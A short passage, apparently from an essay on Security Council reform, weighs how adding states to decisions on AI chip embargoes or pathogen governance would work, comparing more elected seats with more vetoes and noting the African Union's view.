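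A similar rule for AI could bring the Netherlands and South Korea into decisions about a chip embargo that they would have to enforce. It would work less well for pathogens, where every state is affected and the Council would have no obvious way to choose among them. More elected seats would suit that case better, and on Coleman's measure they would reduce the Council's ability to act far less than more vetoes would. But the African Union has said that elected seats alone would not be enough, so this enlargement could still leave African governments dissatisfied.
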